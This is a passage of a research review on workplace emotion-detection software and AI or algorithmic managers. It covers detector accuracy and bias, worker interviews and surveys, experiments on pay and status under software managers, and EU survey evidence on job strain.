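Kaur and colleagues recruited 15 people at a large technology company, nine women and six men, mostly researchers and developers. For one working day, a webcam and a face detector recorded their expressions, and about every 30 minutes they noted in a diary what they were doing and how they felt. The researchers classified both the expressions and the diary entries as positive, neutral or negative, then compared them at the 215 points where they had both.

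The detector's answers matched the diary entries 35.4% of the time. Since the entries were spread fairly evenly over the three categories, a program that always gave the same answer would have scored about a third. The low score was partly because people don't show much emotion at a screen. For 11 of the 15 participants, the detector's top answer was "neutral" all day, and the researchers had to discard that label to get any signal. When they then counted only moments when an emotion rose above the person's usual level, the match rose to 36.3%.

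Adding context, through a rule that treated busy, leaning-in workers as positive, raised the match to 58.6%. However, the researchers derived the rule from interviews with the same 15 people whose diaries they used to test it, so it would probably do less well on other people. The same rule made the original measure worse, lowering it to 30.2%. It also biased readings toward the positive. That could be harmless in a laboratory, but at work it would count a tired person typing hard to meet a deadline as happy.

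The interviews explain some of the errors. The detector labelled one participant's yawns as surprise, which the researchers counted as a positive emotion, so the yawns counted as signs of a good mood. Another participant, who is short and sits far from the screen, looks up at it with raised eyes, and the detector labelled this as anger. "Even my friends tell me I look angry when I'm working," the participant said. A third, who fidgeted and glanced at people passing the office, guessed that this was why the record showed so many bursts of contempt.

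Perhaps the most worrying result is that participants judged 85% of the detector's readings accurate when researchers showed them the record the next day, although the readings had matched their own diaries so poorly. They were judging the activity data as well as the emotion labels, and many had expected the tool to fail completely, so its partial successes may have impressed them. But if people accept a plausible chart over what they wrote the day before, a right to contest an emotion score protects them less than it seems to.

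The test covered only 15 people on one day, and most of them did research at a company that develops such tools. It is still one of the few to compare software with workers' own reports during real work. *Smile, You're on Heavy-Handed Camera* describes a University of Cambridge project that gathered a dataset because existing ones did not represent emotion at work. The project recorded 12 people with cameras, a microphone and a wristband, but the office, factory line and teleconference were simulated.

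### Who gets misread

A detector's error rate can differ widely among workers, which a single figure for the whole workforce doesn't show. The detector Kaur and colleagues used gave "sadness" as a constant background emotion for all nine women but only a minority of the men. The researchers found this encouraging because they could remove the background reading and recover a pattern that fitted earlier research, with women showing more flashes of happiness than men. An employer who used the detector without that correction would see a department in which the women looked permanently sad.

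The race of the people who label training data can affect how software classifies emotions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected social media posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions, and asked other people to name those emotions. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did better than readers who differed on at least two of the three. The gap was modest but statistically significant (0.32 against 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1). Training data is generally labelled by whoever is available, and the main network that Cowen and colleagues used learned from the judgements of English speakers in India. Test data can also be unrepresentative. In both of Dupré and colleagues' video collections, most of the faces are white and most belong to students or university staff, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the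 software would perform in a warehouse with a mixed workforce. Mantello and Ho cite research that found systematic bias in how software reads the emotions of people of colour, and add that vendors seldom adjust their systems for race, gender or culture when they sell them abroad.

Culture affects how strongly people show a feeling. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American reactions and applied it to Japanese ones, or the reverse, it did worse than a local model, mainly because expressions of joy and disgust, among others, were much more intense in the West. Adjusting for each country's usual intensity removed most of the gap. A multinational that doesn't adjust could wrongly conclude that its Japanese staff are disengaged. The meaning of expressions may vary less. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 kinds of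 facial expression had very similar meanings across the cultures it compared. But Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fear as a threat.

The evidence on accent and disability is thinner, and much of the case rests on how the systems work. Voice software that relies on words must first transcribe them. Because words carry most of the information about valence, a transcription error caused by an unfamiliar accent can make the software misjudge the emotion. Some people lack particular facial muscles, and a worker with partial facial paralysis can't produce the smile that the software scores highly. Self-report has limits too, because people with alexithymia have trouble putting their emotions into words. Neither Kaur and colleagues nor El-Tawil and colleagues reported results by accent or disability,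 and Kaur and colleagues' 15 participants were probably too few for that.

### What newer models change

Language models read emotion in text better than the average stranger does. Li and colleagues had 123 social media users submit 729 of their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each post expressed. Human readers and five language models then tried to match those labels. They were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned emotions that were right) and recall (the share of the author's emotions that the reader found). The models averaged 0.40, against 0.32 for the better group of human readers. Their advantage came almost entirely from recall. They found half of the emotions the authors had marked, but only 38% of the emotions they named were ones the author had chosen. In a workplace, software with that precision would often attribute feelings to people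 who don't recognise them.

Current models are far more capable in general than those models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they may not be much better at inferring emotions. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the emotions associated with images, reports that GPT-4o may outperform the newer GPT-5.1. It also reports that the labels in earlier datasets were noisy, and that people sometimes preferred a model's answer to the official one. Some apparent model errors are therefore labeling errors, so published scores could understate what the models can do.

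The newest systems analyse face, voice and words together, which is roughly what Keltner and Cordaro asked for. The benchmarks used to test them often reuse old data. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists at least two benchmarks from 2026 that draw on IEMOCAP, the collection of acted conversations that El-Tawil and colleagues used. One of these, MME-Emotion, has 6,500 questions. According to *MER-R1* (2026), they cover eight kinds of task, including recognising emotions in noisy recordings and inferring what people intend, and a language model grades both the answers and the reasoning behind them.

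Developers present benchmarks like MME-Emotion as tests of emotional intelligence. A high score suggests that a model knows how people usually express feelings and can explain its reading sensibly. Suppose a test asks how someone feels after losing a promotion to a colleague, and the expected answer is "disappointed". An actual worker in that position might be relieved, because she had applied only to please her manager. A model that always gives the typical answer will do well on the test but will be wrong about everyone whose feelings are untypical, and its explanations will sound just as good when it is wrong.

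The tests of these systems use short clips and single posts, while a managing agent might have months of one person's messages and could learn what is normal for them. This may well make its readings more accurate, and the gains that Kaur and colleagues got from context suggest the same. But the agent would have to keep a long record of each worker, so improving accuracy this way requires more monitoring. And a worker who has decided to hide a feeling from the boss will probably hide it in the messages too.

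### A worked example

This example is illustrative and more favorable to the software than most of the results above. A company has 1,000 workers, 50 of them in distress. Its detector flags 80% of those in distress and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

- Of the 50 workers in distress, the detector flags 40 and misses 10.
- Of the 950 others, it flags 95.
- It flags 135 people altogether, of whom 40, or about 30%, are in distress.

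If p is the share of workers in distress, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flags that are correct is s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)). This proportion depends heavily on p. Suppose a detector catches 80% of distressed workers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 10 workers in 1,000 are in distress, it flags 107 people, of whom 8 are distressed. If 200 are in distress, about two thirds of its flags are correct. A vendor who tests on a sample in which half the people are distressed will therefore report a much higher proportion of correct flags than an ordinary office would get.

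A plain accuracy figure is no better. This detector is right about 895 of the 1,000 workers, so a brochure could call it "89.5% accurate", but a program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate.

The company may also run the detector every day. A worker who is well has a 90% chance of avoiding a flag on each shift. If errors are independent from day to day, the chance of avoiding one for 20 shifts is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. About 88% of workers who are well would therefore get at least one false flag in a month of 20 shifts, and an agent that followed up on every flag would question most of the workforce in that time.

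Independent errors are easy to correct for, however. The company could ignore single flags and act only when a worker gets ten or more in 20 shifts. Almost no worker who is well would reach ten by chance, and nearly everyone who was in distress all month would. Cowen and colleagues used the same kind of averaging, and it worked well.

Waiting for ten flags doesn't help if the detector makes the same mistakes about the same people, and the interviews by Kaur and colleagues suggest that it often does. The participant who looks angry to the software when looking up at the screen will look angry tomorrow as well. In the extreme case, the same 95 workers get a false flag on every shift and the other 855 never get one. After a month, the manager would have consistent evidence against 95 people who are fine.

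The 95 false flags may not be spread evenly across groups. Suppose the workers who are well divide into two groups of 475, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of one group and 15% of the other. It then produces about 24 false flags in the first group and 71 in the second. The total is still 95, so the vendor can truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 10%.

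## How do workers respond to having their emotions monitored?

Workers who know that software is monitoring their emotions often adjust the emotions they show, and a few report that its errors cost them pay or led to closer supervision. Americans strongly dislike the idea in surveys, but most respondents were imagining the experience. Researchers have interviewed very few workers who knew their employer was using such software on them.

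### Experience and imagination

For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers in 2021. Six knew that their employers used software to infer their feelings: three customer service representatives, a schoolteacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The other nine, including a custodian, a social worker and an immigration officer, knew of no such software at work. The researchers asked these nine to imagine it added to the monitoring they already had, such as security cameras that could also detect moods. To avoid leading the interviewees, the researchers used words such as "AI" or "surveillance" only after the interviewee did. Roemmich and colleagues also presented these interviews on a conference poster, which is not a separate study.

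*It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024) includes two more people with first-hand experience, a customer support worker and an English teacher who both worked remotely. They were among ten people interviewed about workplace monitoring of all kinds. The researchers also analysed 200 Reddit posts. The recruitment advert used the word "surveillance", which the researchers admit may have attracted people with more negative views.

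The surveys are much larger, but respondents had to imagine being monitored. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion AI Use in the Workplace*, analysed written answers from 395 American adults. A representative sample of the population supplied 289 of them, and the other 106 were people of colour, gender minorities or people who had experienced mental illness, groups the researchers wanted to hear more from. Respondents rated scenarios in which an employer's program detected their emotions for 14 purposes, most of them helpful, and then described the benefits and risks they saw. Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, analysed the ratings from the same survey, with 300 people in the representative sample and 385 in the other.

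### How strong the dislike is

In Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), 70% of 11,004 American adults opposed employers using face recognition to analyse workers' expressions, and 9% favoured it. Fewer (55%) opposed using AI analysis of job performance to decide whom to fire, although being fired does far more harm than having one's face analysed. But more respondents favoured than opposed AI that checks how employees drive on company trips (43% to 34%), which has an obvious safety purpose.

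Roemmich and Andalibi asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, their comfort with having their emotions inferred. The average was 32.5 when an employer did this and about 50 when a healthcare provider did. The researchers told respondents to assume that they had consented and that the employer would not share the information, so comfort in an ordinary workplace might well be lower. The standard deviation was about 33 points, so a good many people must have been fairly comfortable.

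Workers' comfort varied less with the software's purpose than with their trust in their employer. Compared with software meant to understand employees' wellbeing in general, they were about 6 points more comfortable if it was meant to detect a risk of harm to others, and about 3 points less comfortable if it was meant to infer each individual's mental health. People who rated their trust in the employer's handling of sensitive information 20 points higher were about 11 points more comfortable, a bigger gap than between any two purposes. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a vendor's reassuring description of a product won't make staff who already distrust the company much more comfortable.

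People also respond differently to group readings than to individual ones. Inferring mental health only at group level scored about 6 points higher than inferring it for each person. In *Towards Smart Workplaces* (2025), a study of offices that respond to a team's mood, most participants wanted the system to show only general mood levels. They worried that a leader could see their personal data and judge them by it.

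### The claim to emotional privacy

Roemmich and colleagues call a person's privacy over their emotions "emotional privacy." Several interviewees compared their feelings to medical information. The social worker accepted staff surveys about how she felt, because she could choose whether and how to answer, but objected to software that inferred her feelings from her writing or her body's responses. "That's mine," she said of the information. A teacher imagining such a system did not want it to reveal even that she was happy in her job.

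This objection differs from the complaint that the software is inaccurate, because a more accurate detector would make the loss of privacy worse. An employer could fairly reply that people show their feelings at work all the time and that a decent supervisor notices them. The interviewees largely accepted that employers may care about a professional manner, but they objected to inferring what someone feels from that manner, especially when software does it automatically and all day.

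The software's readings are crude and mostly reflect what an onlooker would see, but they can still force a worker to reveal a private health matter that no one had asked about. The healthcare aide described a colleague who was pregnant and hadn't told their employer. After the employer raised the colleague's negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients, she felt forced to disclose the pregnancy to explain the readings. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit, and she left. This account is second-hand and doesn't include the employer's side.

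### What people fear and what has happened

In Corvite and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents raised concerns about losing privacy, 36% about employers believing wrong inferences, and 33% about unfair job decisions, such as being fired or refused a promotion. Respondents came up with these concerns themselves, so more would probably have agreed with each one if asked directly. The researchers deliberately added people from particular groups, so the figures are not estimates for the whole country.

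A remote English teacher interviewed by Sum and colleagues reported receiving notes from her work under emotion software that she had smiled in only 17 of 30 minutes and had made "inappropriate hand movements". When she looked away to pick up a teaching prop, the software counted it as a lack of eye contact. Its flags affected her pay, and under a three-strikes policy they could lead to dismissal.

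The customer support worker said the software flagged her as angry three times on one call, though she never got angry with customers. Each flag could send the call to a supervisor for review, and the reviews led to more monitoring. Human review is supposed to protect workers from this kind of mistake, but she didn't describe the reviews as clearing her.

One customer service representative in Roemmich and colleagues' study described a colleague's performance review that drew partly on webcam emotion tracking. The review suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt whether the colleague could do the job. The schoolteacher said her employer used emotion scores to coach teachers on how they should feel about their lesson plans, and warned that those who did not comply might not be rehired.

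Several interviewees thought the monitoring was bad for their health. One representative said it "drains the snot" out of her, and another worried constantly. A survey respondent with several health conditions expected that knowing about the analysis would harm her mental health, though vendors often sell the software to improve wellbeing. Nobody measured these people's health before and after, so we can't tell from their accounts how much of the strain came from the software and how much from the job.

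Workers' objections seem to vary with the type of job. In customer service, the software enforces emotional displays that the job already demands. One representative's system would whisper to her during calls that she needed to smile more, much as Boyd and Andalibi had predicted from patents. Interviewees in other jobs more often called their feelings irrelevant. A media services worker said that his output should be what matters, regardless of how he feels.

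The immigration officer feared that emotion software might expose officers who disliked new policies, since they could not safely voice disagreement. The schoolteacher disagreed with an automated lesson plan and worried that her face would give her away. In such cases, an emotion reading comes close to a record of dissent. The study included only one to three people from each occupation, so it cannot show which occupations object most.

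### What some people hope for

About 32% of Corvite and colleagues' respondents saw no benefit to themselves from emotion monitoring, although they had just read scenarios that mostly implied one. The most common hope, which 31% of respondents mentioned, was that the employer would notice when someone was struggling and offer support. About 16% hoped for early detection of health problems, 15% for better management of performance or workload, and 11% for a safer workplace.

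These hopes should be taken seriously, because some came from people who badly needed support. One man wanted a system that would alert his employer when he was overrun with work and burnt out. A respondent with obsessive-compulsive disorder hoped that software might detect a relapse early enough for them to act on it themselves. A program could warn of a relapse by reporting only to the worker, but relief from overwork depends on the employer finding out.

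Far fewer, only 3%, mentioned hoping for fairer treatment than a human boss would give. One was a transgender East Asian woman who thought that software might avoid employers' biases. Some expected fairer treatment only if the system was accurate for every group. Pew found more optimism about AI in performance evaluations generally. Among people who saw racial bias in evaluations as a problem, more thought that greater use of AI would improve matters than worsen them. However, Pew's question was not about emotions, and emotion detectors have also shown bias.

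People with mental health conditions were among the most hopeful and the most afraid. One feared that employers would use the software to push staff into unpaid leave, and another thought employers should leave mental health to medical professionals. In Roemmich and Andalibi's representative sample, people in treatment for a mental illness were about 6 points more comfortable than people with no history of one. Only 67 people in that sample were in treatment, and the difference did not appear in the larger second sample.

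Marginalised groups differ in how comfortable they are with emotion AI. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025) summarises a later survey of nearly 600 Americans by Nazanin Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber. It reports that disabled people and minorities were less comfortable with emotion AI, but that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. In Roemmich and Andalibi's second sample, Black respondents were about 7 points more comfortable than white respondents and Asian respondents about 8 points less, so the category "people of colour" hides large differences.

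Pew compared responses by income, not occupation. About 90% of upper-income adults thought workers would feel inappropriately watched if AI analysed how they did their jobs, compared with 70% of lower-income adults. People in low-paid jobs may be more used to monitoring, or less sure what to expect from AI.

### Performing for the system

Workers can adapt by displaying whatever the software rewards. The schoolteacher learned to control her face and lower her voice so the system would not detect stress or annoyance. This was emotional labour, but it also protected her privacy. In the survey, 7.6% of respondents volunteered that they would change their behaviour, and one planned to fake a smile. A disabled respondent expected to spend so much energy hiding natural behaviour, even when alone in the office, that their work would suffer.

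Other workers hide their feelings from the system. In one call centre, staff complained about the monitoring only in person, so that the system could not record what they said. Some workers under other kinds of monitoring also try to control what is recorded. A marketing coordinator told Sum and colleagues that a coworker clicked at random after finishing her work so that the tracking software would count her as busy. An AI manager that supervises by message, as Luna did, could miss real complaints if staff thought anything they wrote might count against them.

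When workers force a friendly voice, the data becomes misleading for an employer who wants to know how they feel, though not for one who only wants them to sound friendly. Workers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to pretend, so the error is likely to be worst among the people a wellbeing program is meant to find.

In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 workers, 50 of them in distress, the detector caught 40 of the 50 and wrongly flagged 95 others. Suppose half of the distressed workers hide it so well that the detector flags them only 10% of the time, the same rate as for workers who aren't distressed. It then catches only about 22 of the 50, and the share of its flags that are correct falls from about 30% to under 20%. Total flags also fall from 135 to about 118, so a manager watching the dashboard might conclude that morale had improved.

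Months of data on each worker would not necessarily help, because if the data records only the emotions a worker puts on, the software will treat them as normal. The software might detect when the worker becomes too tired to keep up the act. That could be useful to someone offering help, but it is also when the worker most wants privacy.

None of the studies measured this loss of accuracy. The evidence that workers perform emotions comes from what they told interviewers, and the example shows only how much the loss could matter.

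### What people say and what they do

Workers' stated attitudes don't reliably predict how many would refuse monitoring. In the survey, 3.5% volunteered that they would quit, turn down a job or withhold consent. One call-centre representative said that when his employer asked staff to sign a document agreeing to camera tracking of their emotions, everyone who wanted to keep the job felt obliged to sign, and one colleague who did not sign willingly had to leave. The employer would see near-universal agreement in the signed forms, but the representative called the choice "all-in-or-nothing". Low rates of refusal are therefore weak evidence that workers don't mind.

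Workers' dislike of emotion monitoring could fade with experience. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' study accepted most of the detector's readings, so people who only imagine emotion software may overstate how much it would bother them. But interviews with current staff could err in either direction, because the workers who hated the software most may already have left, and those who do not know about it cannot describe it. Corvite and colleagues cite research suggesting that people generally act much as they predict in imagined scenarios, though their own study was about attitudes and did not test this.

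The same small group of researchers produced much of this evidence. Andalibi worked on the 15 interviews, the survey covering 14 purposes and the 2025 survey, and she publicly advocates regulating emotion AI in the United States. Pew, which takes no policy positions, found similarly strong opposition, so her views are unlikely to explain the overall result, though they may have had more influence on which harms the interview reports emphasise.

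Workers react differently when the software monitors customers' emotions instead of their own. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, visited a power company's call centre in China for a week and interviewed 13 representatives. The call centre's AI assistant labelled customers' emotions during calls, and one representative complained that it judged tone by volume and mistook normal speech for a bad attitude. Most said they ignored the labels because they could hear how a customer felt. The American representative whose system told her to smile could not dismiss it so easily, because the reading was about her and her employer might see it.

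Qin and colleagues had no usage logs to check whether the representatives ignored the labels, and the other studies also rely on what people said. Many call centres keep recordings from before they bought emotion software, so they could run the software on old and new calls to test directly whether staff began to sound more cheerful once they knew about it. However, the workers were never told that their recordings would be used for this purpose.

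## What changes when the manager is a machine?

In experiments lasting an hour or less, people have generally worked as willingly for a software manager as for a human one, even when the software paid them less, but they tend to feel less respected. Workers managed by such systems for months describe having fewer people to talk to and less room to disagree. Large surveys link performance monitoring by software to exhaustion, but they cannot show how much of it the software causes. None of the software managers in this research inferred workers' moods, so the evidence on how an AI manager could use a worker's feelings comes mostly from chatbots with no authority over anyone.

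### A pay cut that workers took calmly

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft for 382 workers who already played the game. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After every round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents.

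The researchers randomly assigned the workers to four kinds of manager. Some had a human manager, a fellow participant who was good at the task. Others had a human manager who first saw a program's recommendation, without the workers knowing. The rest had either a rule-based program that scored how quickly they progressed towards the pickaxe or a program that had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos.

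| Who rated the worker | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human with the program's advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based program | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| Program trained on crowd ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |
| The workers themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢, had it counted |

The rule-based program paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet its workers rated their treatment as equally fair and reported no clear loss of motivation. Under a human manager, workers felt badly treated when their rating was below their opinion of themselves and well treated when it was above. Under the program, the same gaps affected their sense of fairness much less. Because workers who felt fairly treated in one round were more motivated in the next, the program could pay less without discouraging them.

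Dong and colleagues attribute this to a muted emotional response, because people may be less likely to see disrespect in a low rating if no person chose to give it. But they did not measure emotion; they inferred the muted response from the flat fairness ratings. The results from the group with the advised human managers give the explanation some support, because those workers thought a human was simply rating them, and their sense of fairness again rose and fell with the ratings.

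The rule-based program reduced workers' total pay by only about 4%. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, on top of what they earned in the three rounds, so a typical worker made about $8.34 under the program and $8.67 under a human. The small sums don't explain why workers reacted to a human's low ratings but not to the program's. Still, workers might react to a program's low ratings if they stood to lose as much as a month's rent.

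The program was also less harsh than the headline figure suggests. It did not rate workers below their own rating significantly more often than human managers did. The clearer difference was that it hardly ever rated anyone higher than they rated themselves. A player who considered himself intermediate and was rated intermediate had no reason to feel wronged, and no way of knowing that a human might have called him advanced. Some of what Dong and colleagues call "silent exploitation" was therefore a lack of generosity that workers would struggle to notice, but it could still save an employer a good deal of money.

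The second program, which paid 60% less than the humans, did lower both fairness ratings and motivation. Dong and colleagues suggest that some systems cross a threshold beyond which management feels like coercion. That may be right, but the estimated loss of motivation was 0.14 under this program and 0.07 under the rule-based one, and the margins of error overlap heavily. The experiment is better evidence that a moderate pay cut can pass without protest than of how large a cut would provoke it.

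### When people can push back

The Minecraft workers had nobody to complain to, because they could not talk to one another and the researchers had switched off messages to managers to keep the groups comparable. Wikipedia's volunteers were in a different position in 2010, when ClueBot, a program that automatically deletes vandalism, came up for approval.

Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study of that episode by Jason Thatcher and colleagues, published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026. ClueBot caught about 70% of vandalism at the time, but it also judged volunteers' edits and sometimes overruled them. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders. After contributors objected, the developers refined the program's rules, limited its authority and created a formal way to challenge its decisions. Its error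 rate later fell. Thatcher calls the process a "bot-human-bot negotiation", because contributors could not argue with the program but could appeal to the people who controlled it.

This was a single case with no comparison group, and people who join a long policy debate are not typical of those whose edits a program deletes. Still, it makes the calm in Minecraft seem less likely to reflect human nature. The volunteers had a public place to compare experiences, a committee with power over the program, and no wages to lose by complaining. An ordinary employee may have none of these advantages. Calm under a software manager may therefore mean that workers accept their treatment, or only that they have nowhere to object.

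### Fair but demeaning

An earlier experiment kept the ratings the same and changed only who gave them. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to take a 100-question personality test that lasted about 15 minutes. The workers would earn a $1.30 bonus if their manager, either an algorithm or a researcher, decided that they had taken the test seriously. Both used the same criteria, such as whether someone had given nearly the same answer throughout. The workers learned the result the next day, and the researchers deliberately made half of the verdicts wrong.

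Workers responded similarly whoever the manager was. About 64% in each group took the test seriously, and the groups did not differ significantly in motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to do a similar job again. Workers who took the test seriously but wrongly lost the bonus felt unfairly treated, equally so whether an algorithm or a researcher made the mistake.

The same researchers surveyed 488 people in the UK and got a very different impression. Two thirds disapproved of AI replacing human managers, about twice the share that disapproved of AI assistants or AI co-workers. Aversion was strongest, at 73%, to AI managers whose job includes understanding personal feelings. Dong and colleagues argue that people who have never had an AI manager rely on alarming news stories and underestimate how quickly they would adapt.

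This is probably partly right, but the survey and the experiment tested different objections. Survey respondents who worried that an AI manager would restrict their autonomy, or leave them with no channel for appeal, were much less willing to accept one. An experiment with fifteen minutes of personality questions cannot show whether they were right to worry. People can also disapprove of a change without expecting to work less hard after it.

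Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, found a drawback that did persist with experience. Their five studies examined status, meaning how much other people respect or admire someone. In one, 229 Americans in full-time work imagined an algorithm replacing their boss and expected others to think less of them. Further studies traced this to an assumption that algorithms can manage only simple tasks, so anyone working under one must have a simple job.

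In the last study, about 200 people invented names for a new coffee shop. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, commented on each person's first idea, asked for a better one and gave it a score out of 50. Half the participants believed a person was writing the comments. The software made everyone wait 20 seconds, roughly as long as a human manager would take to type a reply.

Participants who knew their manager was an algorithm felt they had lower status with the company, a modest but noticeable gap of about a third of a standard deviation. They also felt the company had treated them with less politeness, dignity and respect. The gap in trust was clear before the task but smaller and no longer statistically significant afterwards, though the study was too small to show that it had really shrunk.

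Jago and colleagues and the two Dong experiments seem to contradict each other on fairness, largely because they used different questions. The questions in the Dong experiments were about whether the procedure was consistent and whether the result matched the effort, while Jago and colleagues asked whether the company had shown respect. Someone may well think that a program scored her correctly and still feel that a company that valued her would have had a person do it. Respect is probably the more important question when a managing agent handles sick leave or grief.

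### Why short experiments disagree with working life

These studies also differ in how much the workers stood to lose, how long they were under the manager, what they knew, and who decided what counted as good work.

| Study | At stake | Length | What people knew about the manager | Who set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, Minecraft | Up to 50¢ a round on top of $7.80 | About 40 minutes | Human or program, but not that a program advised some humans | Each manager rated in its own way |
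| Dong and colleagues, personality test | $1.30 | 15 minutes, result next day | Algorithm or researcher | The researchers, identically for both groups |
| Jago and colleagues, coffee shop | $1 for the best 20% of names | Two rounds of feedback | Half wrongly believed it was a person | GPT-3, for both groups |
| Leeds School of Business, ClueBot | Deleted edits, no pay | Weeks of debate | Everyone knew it was a program | Developers, who revised it after objections |

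Participants in the paid experiments could not lose a job and did not have to face the same manager the following week. Over time, workers' reactions could weaken or grow stronger. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* cites the psychologist Cornelius König, who finds that monitored workers may briefly change their behaviour but soon return to their normal routines. Irritation with a software manager might fade in the same way. But a bonus that is always slightly too low, or a shift pattern that never suits the worker, does more damage the longer it lasts.

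Workers' reactions depend on what they think a decision means, as well as on whether they have been told that the manager is software. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a freelancing site. When top performers were allowed, without explanation, to switch off monitoring software, their productivity fell by nearly 20%. It did not fall when they were told that the permission was a reward for impressive work. Both groups had the same software and the same freedom, so the difference must have come from how they interpreted the decision. Many short experiments leave this out because their participants have no history with the employer from which to guess its motives.

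Who sets the standard probably explains much of the gap between Minecraft and the personality test. In the personality test, the algorithm and the researcher followed the same rule, so the algorithm could not be less generous. In Minecraft, the programs and the humans applied different standards for "advanced", and the workers never saw a definition. Giving workers a say also helps. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), Aloisi and De Stefano, two labour lawyers who want collective bargaining over such systems, cite an OECD experiment in three German firms. Consulting the workers there preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality.

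### Fewer people to talk to

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. For five of them, the system had taken on the role of a manager, in the sense that everyone expected staff to follow its output. Two crew members at chain outlets and a supply chain analyst worked with scheduling systems, while a recruiting director and a marketing manager worked with software that recommends decisions. None of these systems was a conversational agent like Luna.

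One crew member described the scheduling system as a new manager, with a human coming in once a week to check that staff were following it. The other said, "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers". Lee and colleagues conclude that human managers had not only handed out shifts but also answered staff's questions, negotiated exceptions with them and helped them learn how the place worked. When the software took over the rota, people had fewer reasons to start those conversations.

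This finding rests mainly on what one person said, and a scheduling system that cannot talk is weak evidence about an agent that can. A managing agent might answer questions patiently at two in the morning, which few human managers do. But it would not necessarily replace what the crew member missed, which included other workers as well as managers.

The interviews also show how a recommendation can become hard to reject. The recruiting director said that once the software had made its suggestion, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Staff had to justify their choice to the team only when they disagreed with the software. If a managing agent recommended a warning for someone it had labelled disengaged, the human reviewer would likewise have to justify rejecting the warning but not approving it, and would have to argue against a score that looks like a measurement.

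The crew member who missed his colleagues had also noticed that one person always seemed to get the bar station, and he wondered whether speed was really the reason. Explaining a single shift could not have answered him, because his complaint was about the pattern. Similarly, a worker who suspects that an agent gives her the difficult customers because it has inferred that she is calm would need to see months of assignments, probably including other people's.

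Not everyone resented the systems. The supply chain analyst complained about colleagues who ignored the software's output, because doing so "breaks everything for everyone else". The crew member admitted that his team would follow the schedule for a while after someone nagged them and then go back to doing as they liked. Workers' feelings about a software manager seem to depend a good deal on whether they can see what it is coordinating.

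### Strain, and what the surveys can't show

Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of employees across the EU, 19% said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% said one allocates their tasks and 10% said one sets their working hours. These employees described their jobs as more demanding, including emotionally, than other employees did. They were also more likely to experience job strain, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed the resources a job provides, such as autonomy and support.

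Performance monitoring was associated with the worst outcomes for employees. Monitored employees in strained jobs reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family and less engagement than monitoring and strain would separately predict, though Eurofound describes this extra effect as small. Automated task allocation had no such effect, and automated scheduling seemed to soften the effects of strain slightly, so software management in general does not seem to be the problem.

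Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), using a different survey covering all 27 EU countries, also found differences between practices. Overall, workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, found it harder to take breaks and reported more stress. Algorithmic management was most strongly linked to less discretion and more intense work where software directed how or how fast people did a task, and the link was stronger when several practices applied at once.

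All these findings are correlations, and at least three things could produce them besides harm from the software:

- Employers may install monitoring where the work is already stressful. Call centres and haulage firms have tight targets and work that is easy to count, and they would be tiring without software.
- A manager may buy monitoring software because a team is struggling, so that the strain comes first.
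- Exhausted workers may be more aware of the software, and so more likely to report it.

Statistical controls for sector and occupation help with the first of these, but much less with the others. The surveys could also understate the harm, since the people who suffered most may have quit before answering. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias found the harmful associations almost only in Central and Eastern Europe, while job quality in Western countries was generally neither better nor worse. They think labour market institutions explain the contrast, in which case the same monitoring tool could be harmless in one country and exhausting in another. Different industries, or different ways of using the tools, might also explain the regional difference.

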